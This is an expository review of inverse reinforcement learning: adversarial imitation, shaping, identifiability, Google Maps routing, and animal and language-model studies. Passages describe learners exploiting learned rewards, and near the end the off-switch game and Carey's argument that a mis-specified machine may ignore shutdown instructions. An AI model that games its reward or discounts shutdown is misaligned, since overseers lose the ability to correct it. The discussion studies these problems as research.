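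Accuracy near 50% does not prove success either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table game Klask, reports a GAIL run in which the classifier's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing. Training looked stable, but the learner played badly. The researchers then varied the distance between the player's peg and the ball, and found that the classifier's score fell steadily as the distance grew. The classifier had learned a sensible feature, but the differences in score were too small for the policy to learn from. Practitioners can run the same check on any feature that should matter.

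### When the policy exploits the reward

An undertrained classifier causes the opposite problem. The policy can find and repeat behaviour that the classifier wrongly scores as expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, uses three precautions: several classifier updates for each policy update, a limit on the size of the rewards, and a store of past examples. The store serves the same purpose as the set of old policies in Ng and Russell's loop.

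Some exploits come from the reward formula. GAIL's reward is always positive, so in a task that ends on success, the learner may do better by not finishing. If hovering near the goal earns 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, hovering forever is worth 10, while a final step with D = 0.99 is worth only 4.6. A reward that is always negative can instead teach the learner to end the task as soon as possible, even by crashing. Letting the simulation continue after the goal, as Ng and Russell did in their grid, removes the incentive to delay.

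The learned reward alone isn't enough to detect these problems, because it keeps changing and may fall even as the policy improves. Detecting them requires a fixed measure, such as the gap between the policy's feature totals and those of demonstrations held back from training. If the learned reward rises but that gap doesn't shrink, the policy is probably exploiting the classifier.

### When results depend on the random seed

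Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because the networks start from different random weights and the learner tries different actions. Diwan and colleagues plotted all 20 of their runs on Ant. Performance improved fairly steadily in the TRIRL runs but rose and fell in the GAIL runs, so a GAIL run's result also depended on when it stopped. Diwan and colleagues also trained new policies on frozen rewards from AIRL and another earlier method, and only a fraction of the seeds produced a useful policy.

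Outside a benchmark, the observer has no true reward with which to score the runs and pick the best. The observer can use the held-back demonstrations here too, to choose a run and decide when to stop it, as long as some others are kept aside for the final test. If several runs match those demonstrations equally well but their rewards rank new behaviour differently, the data don't determine what the demonstrator wants, and averaging the runs would only hide the disagreement.

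## Checking whether the learned reward is the right one

A learned policy that matches held-back demonstrations is good evidence that the learner imitates well, but much weaker evidence that the learned reward is what the demonstrator pursues. An observer who wants to explain the behaviour, or to use the reward in a new setting, needs other tests.

In the corridor with γ at 0.5, the rewards (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0.2, 0, 1) all make "always go right" the best policy, so we can't tell them apart even from endless recordings of a faultless walker. Suppose a barrier then blocks the move from square 2 to square 3, so that a walker who tries it stays in square 2.

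| Reward | Total from staying in square 1 | Total from staying in square 2 | Choice once the barrier is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | square 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | square 1 |

All three rewards get a perfect score on an imitation test in the open corridor. But if the walker's true reward is (−1, 0, 1), a learner with (0.2, 0, 1) will settle in the one square the walker wanted to avoid.

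### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, which they call shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

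F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀). The learner can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the argument to soft Q-values, which also fall by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so shaping doesn't change how often a softmax demonstrator makes each mistake.

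When a task ends, no later term cancels the potential of the final state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential to zero in every state that ends the task.

The 1999 theorem also has a converse, restated in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection. If an extra reward doesn't have this form, then for some dynamics and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. Shaping is therefore the only change that is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. Many other changes are safe in a particular environment, such as those between the three corridor rewards, which don't differ by shaping.

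### When shaping stops being harmless

If the reward is (0.2, 0, 1) and the potential is 1 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere, the walker now earns 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for stepping from square 2 to square 3. It earns 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 for staying in square 3 and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for leaving it. The walker therefore earns 0.5 for each step that ends in square 3, instead of 1 for each step that begins there. It still earns 0.2 for each step from square 1.

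If the observer stores this reward by the square where each step ends, the learner still acts correctly after the barrier goes up. Pushing against the barrier doesn't end in square 3, so it earns nothing, and the learner stays in square 1. But many methods store a reward for each state and action, which here means 0.5 for going right from square 2. The two versions are identical in the open corridor. With the barrier up, a learner using the state-and-action version walks to square 2 and pushes against the barrier for ever, because its stored reward gives that a total of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for staying put. Under the true reward it collects only 0.2.

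Shaping causes harm once someone averages it over the old dynamics, because the averaged reward contains the old transition probabilities P. Rawat and Rust write it as r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

A new discount factor causes problems even if the observer stores the reward by where each step ends. Suppose the shaping used γ₁ and the learner plans with γ₂. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and the learner receives an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time it arrives in s′. The observed behaviour does not limit the size of Φ, so this extra reward can be large. With a potential of 1,000 in square 1, a change from 0.5 to 0.49 adds a bonus of 10 for every arrival there, ten times the reward of 1 for square 3.

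In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, some rewards that fit the same behaviour are as far apart as two rewards can be, unless actions make no difference to what happens next in the environment. This result concerns all the rewards that the recordings allow, but a method that favours small rewards won't produce a potential of 1,000, so its errors will usually be milder.

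### What mistakes reveal

An observer can use softmax mistakes to tell the three rewards apart, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward the walker loses by making it. A soft walker on square 1 goes right 67% of the time under (−1, 0, 1), 54% under (0, 0, 1) and 51% under (0.2, 0, 1). But an observer who watched only that square would need more than a thousand choices to tell 54% from 51%.

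Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much each type of demonstrator reveals about the reward. If the demonstrator follows either softmax model, and the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness, only two ambiguities remain. One is shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average, as with the penalty of 1,000 for a landing that never happened. Neither affects the ranking of policies in the original environment, so the learned reward is safe to use there.

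If the demonstrator is optimal, the reward functions that fit its behaviour have the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently. These differences matter when the learner can't carry out the best policy, for example because it has a smaller budget. However, if the demonstrator always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the reward functions that fit the recordings may also have different best policies.

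Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a maximum causal entropy demonstrator:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where π is the demonstrator's policy and λ is the weight on keeping choices random. The observer can choose any list of state values v, and each list gives exactly one reward. In the corridor, a reward for each square and action has six unknowns, but the walker's policy supplies only three independent probabilities. The three numbers left over are the values of the squares. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes now and how much comes later.

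### Extra data that narrow the set

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, from different discount factors or different dynamics, can determine the reward up to a constant. This works because changing the discount factor or the dynamics can separate present reward from future reward. The theorem makes strong assumptions. Both demonstrators must follow the maximum causal entropy model with a known λ, and the observer must know every action probability and both sets of dynamics.

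The two environments must also be what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. They fail this condition if there are two non-constant potentials, one for each environment, that change the reward for each state and action by the same amount in both.

Watching the walker under two different discount factors is enough to determine the reward for every square and action in the corridor, but watching before and after the barrier goes up is not. The blocked step ends in square 2 instead of square 3, so any potential that is equal in those two squares changes the rewards in the same way with or without the barrier. Watching once more with a barrier between squares 1 and 2 would remove the remaining ambiguity.

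Cao and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten states, five actions and a randomly generated reward. They fitted a reward to one policy, with a discount factor γ of 0.95, from six random starting points. All six runs reproduced the policy almost exactly but learned the wrong reward. When they added the policy that the true reward produces with γ at 0.25, every run recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

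The simulation used exact policies. If the policies were estimated from recordings, using two similar discount factors would magnify the estimation errors, even though the theorem would still apply. An experimenter also usually can't set a person's discount factor. Comparing people who plan over different horizons is more practical, but it requires them to want the same things.

A deadline can help in a similar way, because a demonstrator's choices change as time runs out. In the corridor, recordings of a three-step task that starts in square 1 are enough in principle, if the observer knows the reward for finishing in each square and has enough repetitions to estimate the policy at every step.

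### Assumptions that narrow the set

If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. Cao and colleagues show that, for deterministic dynamics, a maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the corridor, square 1 leads to squares 1 and 2, and square 2 leads to squares 1 and 3, so all the squares are linked.

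A shopper who goes from home to one of several shops and always returns home fails this requirement, because home has no link to any shop. Adding 1 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every shop would never change the shopper's choices. The requirement is the technical condition in the AIRL theorem of Fu and colleagues. Cao and colleagues found that its original wording was too weak on some readings.

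The recordings can be used to test the assumption of a state-only reward. For a soft walker with such a reward, the log-odds of going right in squares 1 and 3 must add up to the log-odds in square 2. For the reward (0, 0, 1), the log-odds are 0.16 in square 1 and 0.53 in square 3, which add up to 0.69 in square 2. If the recorded choices clearly break this rule, either the reward depends on the action or the walker isn't choosing by softmax.

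Economists more often assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this the anchor action. The assumption removes one unknown per state, which leaves as many unknowns as independent action probabilities, so the softmax model determines the remaining rewards. Leaving is a natural anchor. For example, in their study of readers of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up the story to zero.

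A reward learned from a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour, so the observer gets no warning. Suppose the walker's true reward is (0.2, 0, 1), and the observer has the right reward for going left from squares 1 and 2 but assumes that going left from square 3 earns 0 instead of 1. The formula then gives a reward of 0.5 for going right from square 2 or 3, the same reward that made the learner push against the barrier.

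### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Suppose a soft walker faces a new toll on the step from square 2 to square 3, and nothing else changes. The rewards that fit the old behaviour differ only by amounts that are the same for every policy. Subtracting the toll from each reward doesn't change that, so they all predict the same response. To calculate that response, the observer must know how much the toll matters to the walker, in the units of the reward.

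The same prediction can fail for a faultless walker. With a toll of 0.9, crossing from square 2 is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A walker with rewards (0, 0, 1) still crosses, because the alternative is worth nothing, but one with rewards (0.2, 0, 1) turns back, because square 1 is worth 0.2.

Rawat and Rust cite two more general studies, by Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021 and van der Laan and colleagues in 2026, which find that important classes of predictions hold even though the reward is only partly identified. They also report a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues that the learned reward is certain to transfer if the demonstrations come from environments with linearly independent transition matrices, even if the observer can't fully identify it. So it is worth checking whether the plausible rewards lead to different answers to the question at hand before spending money on identifying the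 true one.

### Deciding with the whole feasible set

When the rewards disagree and no more data are available, the observer is left with the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour. If each reward in the corridor lies between −1 and 1 and all combinations are equally likely, two-thirds of the feasible set favours square 2 once the barrier is up, and one-third favours square 1.

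*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they handle this disagreement. Many use an arbitrary reward from the set, on the assumption that it is close to the true one, and this often fails in a new environment.

More cautious methods minimise the largest possible loss. A walker who starts in square 1 and stays there could lose up to 2 compared with moving to square 2, while one who moves could lose at most 1. Staying on a third of the runs and moving on the rest limits the expected loss to 2/3. Such caution can give up a lot of reward in ordinary cases, and the calculation is hard in large problems.

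Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. A policy's total is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The observer therefore only has to find this average function, called the centroid, and plan with it once. In the corridor, the centroid is (−0.42, −0.17, 0.5), and planning with it sends the learner to square 2.

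The average depends on which rewards the observer counts as equally likely, and a uniform spread favours some policies over others. In the corridor, "always go right" is optimal for a quarter of all rewards, although it is only one of eight deterministic policies. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a bounded set of rewards in which the rewards that fit each policy take up the same volume. They derive a formula for the centroid and estimate it from demonstrations alone.

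The centroid of the feasible rewards is a reasonable basis for a decision, but it isn't evidence of the demonstrator's true reward. If the walker's true reward is (0.2, 0, 1), using the centroid leads to the wrong square. When the feasible rewards differ widely and the learner can ask somebody, it is better to ask than to average the rewards.

Knowledge about the form of the reward can also guide the choice. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider demonstrators whose goals change over time, like the mouse that fetches water and then returns to its nest, and look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes. Some earlier methods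 required the number of different rewards in advance, but this algorithm finds both the number and the times of the changes. However, it needs the demonstrator's policy at every time step, so the observer must record many repetitions of the same task.

### A wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses

All these results assume the observer has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate prove limits on how wrong that model can be before the conclusions become unreliable. These limits depend on what the observer wants to use the reward for.

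An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the best policy in the original environment if the demonstrator follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most common. If route C is best, a driver who takes it on most mornings qualifies, however the other trips are split among the remaining routes. A driver who has barely heard of C doesn't qualify, because he will rarely take it.

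Ranking all the policies correctly is much harder. Under either softmax model, the observer can safely be wrong only about the overall amount of randomness, because that error just rescales the reward. Any other error can change the ranking, such as missing that a walker takes more care in some squares than in others. If the observer instead assumes the demonstrator is optimal, any error in the model can change the ranking.

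Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are especially harmful because they can make the observer wrong about even the best policy. Suppose a soft walker has the reward (0, 0, 1) and a γ of 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9. The state-only reward that reproduces the walker's choices exactly is then (0, −0.14, 0.39). The true rewards for squares 1 and 2 are equal, but the observer infers a higher reward for square 1. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the dynamics, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where the maximum distance is 1.

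Another of their theorems implies that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. This is less alarming than it sounds because the proof uses rewards very close to zero, for which the demonstrator barely cares what happens. For example, a walker who goes right 50.1% of the time could easily be mistaken for one who prefers left. An observer with good reason to think the demonstrator cares about the outcome can rule out such rewards.

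These theorems describe the worst case and don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors but better models reduce them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even if it never becomes exact.

### A test protocol

Four checks cover different parts of the problem, and the cheaper ones come first.

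1. **Held-out trajectories.** Set some demonstrations aside and compare the learner with them, using both the probability it gives to the recorded actions and the gap in each feature total. It is better to hold back whole starting points or destinations than random trips, because the learner must then cope with situations it hasn't seen. Failure means that something is wrong with the reward, the policy or the model of behaviour. Success is evidence of imitation only, since the six wrong rewards in Cao and colleagues' simulation would all have passed.

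2. **Retraining from scratch.** Freeze the reward, discard the policy and train several new policies with different random seeds. This shows whether the reward can produce the behaviour without the policy that grew up alongside it. The almond-pouring robot of Finn and colleagues failed this check. If a new policy does badly, the observer should first rule out a failure of reinforcement learning by comparing its score with the demonstrator's. Passing doesn't identify the reward, since all three corridor rewards lead a new learner to go right.

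3. **Retraining under altered dynamics.** Change where some actions lead, train a new policy on the frozen reward, and compare it with what the demonstrator does after the same change. Rawat and Rust describe such a test by Fu and colleagues, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot trained with GAIL failed completely, while AIRL's reward led to a new crawling gait. The most informative change is one that splits the candidate rewards, as the barrier does, so the observer should compute their best policies first. The demonstrator needs time to get used to the change, or the test will mistake confusion for preference. A pass covers only the change that the observer tried.

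4. **Distance between rewards.** This check needs a second reward for comparison. In a simulation it can be the true one. Otherwise, the observer can compare rewards from different seeds, different subsets of the demonstrations or different assumptions about the discount factor.

Adding up the squared differences between two rewards is a misleading way to measure the distance between them. Doubling a reward can produce a large distance without changing behaviour, and a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. The STARC distances of Skalse and Abate avoid this by removing the effects of shaping and of moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, scaling what is left to a standard size, and measuring the difference. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits how much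 a learner can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. EPIC, an earlier distance, does not take the dynamics into account and has weaker guarantees.

A STARC distance applies only to one set of dynamics and one discount factor. In the open corridor, a version that standardises rewards with the "always go right" policy puts (−1, 0, 1) and (0.2, 0, 1) only 0.21 apart. With the barrier up and square 3 out of reach, the same two rewards are 1 apart, because they rank the remaining policies in opposite orders. The observer should measure distances in the environment where the learner will work. If runs that imitate equally well produce rewards that are far apart there, the recordings don't determine what the learner should do.

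## Learning from the recorded behaviour of people, animals and language models

The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, where the aim is to suggest the route a traveller would have chosen. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues fitted a reward to 110 million trips and tested it on another 10 million. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still knew of no larger published application.

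### Routes in Google Maps

In this model, each of about 200 million road segments worldwide is a state, and a turn onto the next segment is an action. Every move has a reward of zero or less, and a trip ends at its destination. The trips came from people who used the app's navigation mode over two weeks. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and split the rest by date into training and test sets.

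The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road type and surface condition. The reward for each move combines a neural network's score of its features with a separate adjustment for that move, which allows for whatever the features miss. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are these adjustments, and an L1 penalty, like Ng and Russell's, pushes most of them towards zero.

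Route finding suits a learned reward because each destination creates a slightly different MDP. A policy would have to store a turn for every combination of road segment and destination, whereas the reward changes only at the destination. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how Google therefore calculates the rewards once for the whole map and stores them. A fast search then finds the best path for each request, without running the neural network while the user waits.

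### Planning on 200 million road segments

Maximum entropy fitting requires planning again after every change in the reward, and the worldwide map is too large to fit in an accelerator's fast memory. Barnes and colleagues reduced the work in four ways.

- They divided the world into regions and trained a reward for each in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the learner has to consider every reasonable route between a trip's start and end.

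- They compressed the map. If a segment had only one exit, they merged it with the next segment. They also split segments with many exits, because the table that holds the map reserves as many places for every segment as the busiest one needs. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

- They began the soft values closer to the answer. The usual calculation starts from the destination, and information spreads outwards by one segment per pass. Barnes and colleagues first ran an ordinary shortest-path search to find the best route from every segment, and then improved those values. This made training 16% faster.

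- They used soft values only near the recorded route and the shortest-path planner everywhere else.

The last idea is a new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It starts with the best-route values and applies the soft update H times. It uses the result to choose the first H turns off the recorded route at random, giving better turns a higher probability, and then follows the best route to the destination. The reward step compares the segments on these simulated routes with those the driver used, as in the maximum entropy fit.

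Setting H to zero gives a form of maximum margin planning, 1 gives a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and infinity gives maximum entropy. An H of 10 had the highest accuracy in the tests and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this is because people compare nearby options carefully and plan the rest of the trip roughly. A finite H also avoids a numerical problem. With no discount factor, maximum entropy adds up the weights of infinitely many routes, including those that go round in circles, and this sum has no finite value if the penalty for driving in circles is close to zero.

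Even with these savings, the worldwide model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster of graphics processors.

### What the 16 to 24% gain means

Barnes and colleagues counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. They compared the routes chosen using the learned rewards with the fastest route, and with the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

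| Method | Driving, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| RHIP, linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% | not run |
| Maximum entropy, full reward | 50.1% | 54.9% | not run |
| RHIP, full reward | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

The gains of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, are relative to the hand-tuned penalties, and equal about 7 and 11 percentage points. Only the driving figure is worldwide, because Google didn't have two-wheeler data everywhere. The overlap between the suggested and actual routes, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% worldwide.

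Most of the improvement came from the richer reward. Replacing the linear reward with the richer one added 5 to 6 points in the test cities, while replacing maximum entropy with RHIP added less than 1. RHIP mainly helps by making the richer reward practical to train.

One of the millions of separate adjustments fixed a routing error in Nottingham. Google's map listed a road there as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so training added a large positive amount to that segment's reward. This improved the route by correcting for an error in the map, which means the learned reward contains such corrections alongside real preferences.

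Another reason not to read the reward as a list of preferences is that all the trips took place while the app was giving directions. A driver who simply follows directions reveals little except what the app suggested. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make this point in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, in their review of route and activity studies. They also warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict how people would respond to a toll or a closure. Predicting this for a whole city also requires a model of congestion, because a quiet street becomes busy if enough drivers switch to it.

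The study therefore supports using the reward to suggest routes under roughly the same conditions as in the recordings. Barnes mentions improvements in live experiments on users but gives no figures. Tran and colleagues found little evidence in the transport literature up to August 2026 of how learned models perform when a city actually changes its roads or prices.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

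Studies of animals have an advantage over studies of drivers, because an experimenter can change what the animal wants. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, seeks the constant temperature at which it grew up if it had food there, and moves away from that temperature if it had none. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test whether their method could recover a known preference.

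The researchers raised worms at 20°C, either fed or starved, and put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. The temperature at the centre of the plate was 17, 20 or 23°C, and they tracked the worms for an hour. A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so they described its state by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing.

A crawling worm tends to keep going in the same direction even when it has no reason to. The model therefore starts from P(s′ | s), the probability of reaching state s′ by drifting. It assumes that the worm changes this probability according to the value of the new state:

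π(s′ | s) is proportional to P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)).

If a worm would drift into warmer and cooler states equally often, but the value v of the warmer state is 1 higher, the worm enters the warmer state 73% of the time. v includes a penalty for departing from the drift. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the v that made the recorded movements most probable, while penalising abrupt differences in v between neighbouring states. They could then calculate the reward directly from v.

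For the fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. They favoured states with rising temperature below 20°C and states with falling temperature above it. For the starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at surrounding temperatures. Both results agree with what was already known about the worms' preferences.

This agreement is a fairly easy test, since a plot of where the worms ended up shows much the same thing. Yamaguchi and colleagues also made four checks on the more specific claim that fed worms use the rate of temperature change:

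- A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted unseen movements better than one with temperature alone.
- Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C, whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C.
- Artificial data from worms moving at random did not produce the same pattern.
- The pattern reappeared in a second strain of worms, which lacked a type of nerve cell that isn't needed for this behaviour.

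The most persuasive evidence came from removing a pair of nerve cells called AFD, which earlier recordings had shown to respond to changes in temperature. Without them, the worms moved towards the cold and the inferred values no longer depended on the rate of temperature change. Removing another type of temperature-sensing cell, AWC, had no such effect. The study supports a claim about which information the worms use to steer and locates part of that ability in the AFD cells. Sharp turns were too rare in the data for the method to explain.

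### Thirsty mice in a maze

A mouse is harder to model because its goals change during a recording. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the animal pursues one of a few reward functions at each step and switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. The method alternates between estimating which reward function was active at each step and fitting each reward function to the steps assigned to it.

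They applied it to recordings of 20 mice in a dark maze with 127 positions, one of which had a water port. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and the other ten had free access to water beforehand. For the thirsty group, the method found one intention that led straight to the port and another that led back to the entrance. The first was more common early in a trajectory, and the second was more common later. For the other group, it found one intention that kept the mice wandering in the maze and another that took them to the entrance, but no water-seeking intention.

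The comparison is useful because the maze and the method were the same for both groups. The method found a desire for water only in the group that the experimenters had made thirsty. The names of the intentions are less certain. Zhu and colleagues call the return to the entrance "tired", but a mouse might also go back because it is frightened or has finished drinking.

The number of intentions is also partly a matter of judgement. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, reanalysed the thirsty group with a small neural network that tracks the mouse's history, which allows for influences such as the port giving water at most once every 90 seconds. They found three intentions: seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, the model's average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method, which means that it typically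 gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52% instead of 48%. More intentions improved prediction slightly further, but they settled on three because most of the improvement had come by then and the task had two obvious goals.

Comparing an inferred reward with the researcher's own idea of the goal is a weaker test. For example, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares inferred rewards for the maze with a hand-made map that peaks at the water port. A measurement from the animal's brain is more independent. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the spontaneous behaviour of mice, such as grooming and sniffing, with recorded levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward. The correlation was about 0.3, which is evidence of a link but accounts for only about 9% of the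 variation.

### Rewards for language models

Writing can also be treated as a sequence of actions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The dynamics are known exactly, because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers is behavioural cloning.

Several groups have used the same answers to learn a reward instead. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn and found that it did better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially at keeping the model's answers varied. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses adversarial training to learn a score for each token of a worked solution. The scores can guide training and help choose the best of several attempts at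 a problem.

Most work on rewards for language models uses preference comparisons. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) distinguish learning from demonstrations, in which an expert shows what to do, from learning from preferences, in which a person says which of two or more results is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on learning from preferences.

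The two kinds of data lead to different calculations. Maximum entropy divides exp(R) for a demonstrated answer by Z, which here is a sum over every possible answer. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers answer X to answer Y is

exp(R(X)) / [exp(R(X)) + exp(R(Y))].

The normalizing constant for a comparison has only two terms, so learning a reward from comparisons is an ordinary classification problem and requires no reinforcement learning until the reward is finished. Learning from demonstrations usually needs the policy step to estimate the normalizing constant, Z.

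Comparisons can also reveal preferences that demonstrations never show. For example, an observer who has only seen a driver take route C could ask whether the driver would rather take A or B. If the driver chooses A 73% of the time, the weight on speed is higher by 1. People can also compare answers that they couldn't have written themselves. However, one comparison between two answers contains at most one bit of information, whereas a good demonstration picks out one answer from very many possible ones. Both calculations assume that people make mistakes in the softmax pattern.

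### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

Someone who wants to know what a company has trained its model to do could apply inverse reinforcement learning to the model's outputs. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. An auditor who has both models can therefore calculate the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of one answer from 20% to 60% and lowers that of another from 40% to 10%. The first answer's reward is then higher by 0.1 × (ln 3 + ln 4), or about 0.25.

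In practice, the auditor may have only the trained model's outputs, and training rarely reaches the exact optimum. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the rewards that had been used to train small language models to be less toxic. Their best inferred reward predicted human preferences with more than 80% accuracy. Training new models on inferred rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the original training had, or more.

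This is good evidence that the method can recover the main aim of training when that aim is as simple as avoiding toxic language, but weaker evidence that it would find an aim nobody was looking for. A reward can classify most examples correctly while missing a rare exception, such as a topic on which training rewarded false answers. Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different rewards could explain the same model's behaviour. An auditor could use the recovered reward to form suspicions, then test each one by giving the model prompts for which the candidate rewards rank responses differently.

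### Learning human aims from human behaviour

Russell makes inverse reinforcement learning part of a plan for keeping powerful machines under control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that machines should learn what people want in general, not just how they drive or write. He sets out three principles: the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

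One reason to learn a reward function from behaviour is that a complete objective is difficult to write down. A person who asks a machine for coffee also wants it not to knock anyone over on the way, and no list of such conditions is ever complete. But people's behaviour reflects many of these unstated wishes. Almost everything people do, and much of what they write, contains some evidence of what they care about.

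Uncertainty about the objective also gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If the machine lets the user decide first, and the user always knows which case applies, the user will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average. A machine that was certain its plan was good would expect no benefit from waiting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues develop this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

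The argument depends on how often the machine expects the user to make the wrong decision. If it expects this a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 5, still more than going ahead. If it puts the figure at 40%, waiting is worth only 3.2, less than going ahead without asking. Ryan Carey makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). A machine with a mistaken model of people or their possible preferences can conclude that an instruction to shut down contains no useful information. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to defer, but it doesn't replace a reliable off switch.

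### When the person knows the machine is learning

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators act as they would if no machine were learning from them. A person who wants to help a machine learn would often behave differently, for example by exaggerating a movement or showing a mistake and correcting it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) modelled this kind of teaching in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

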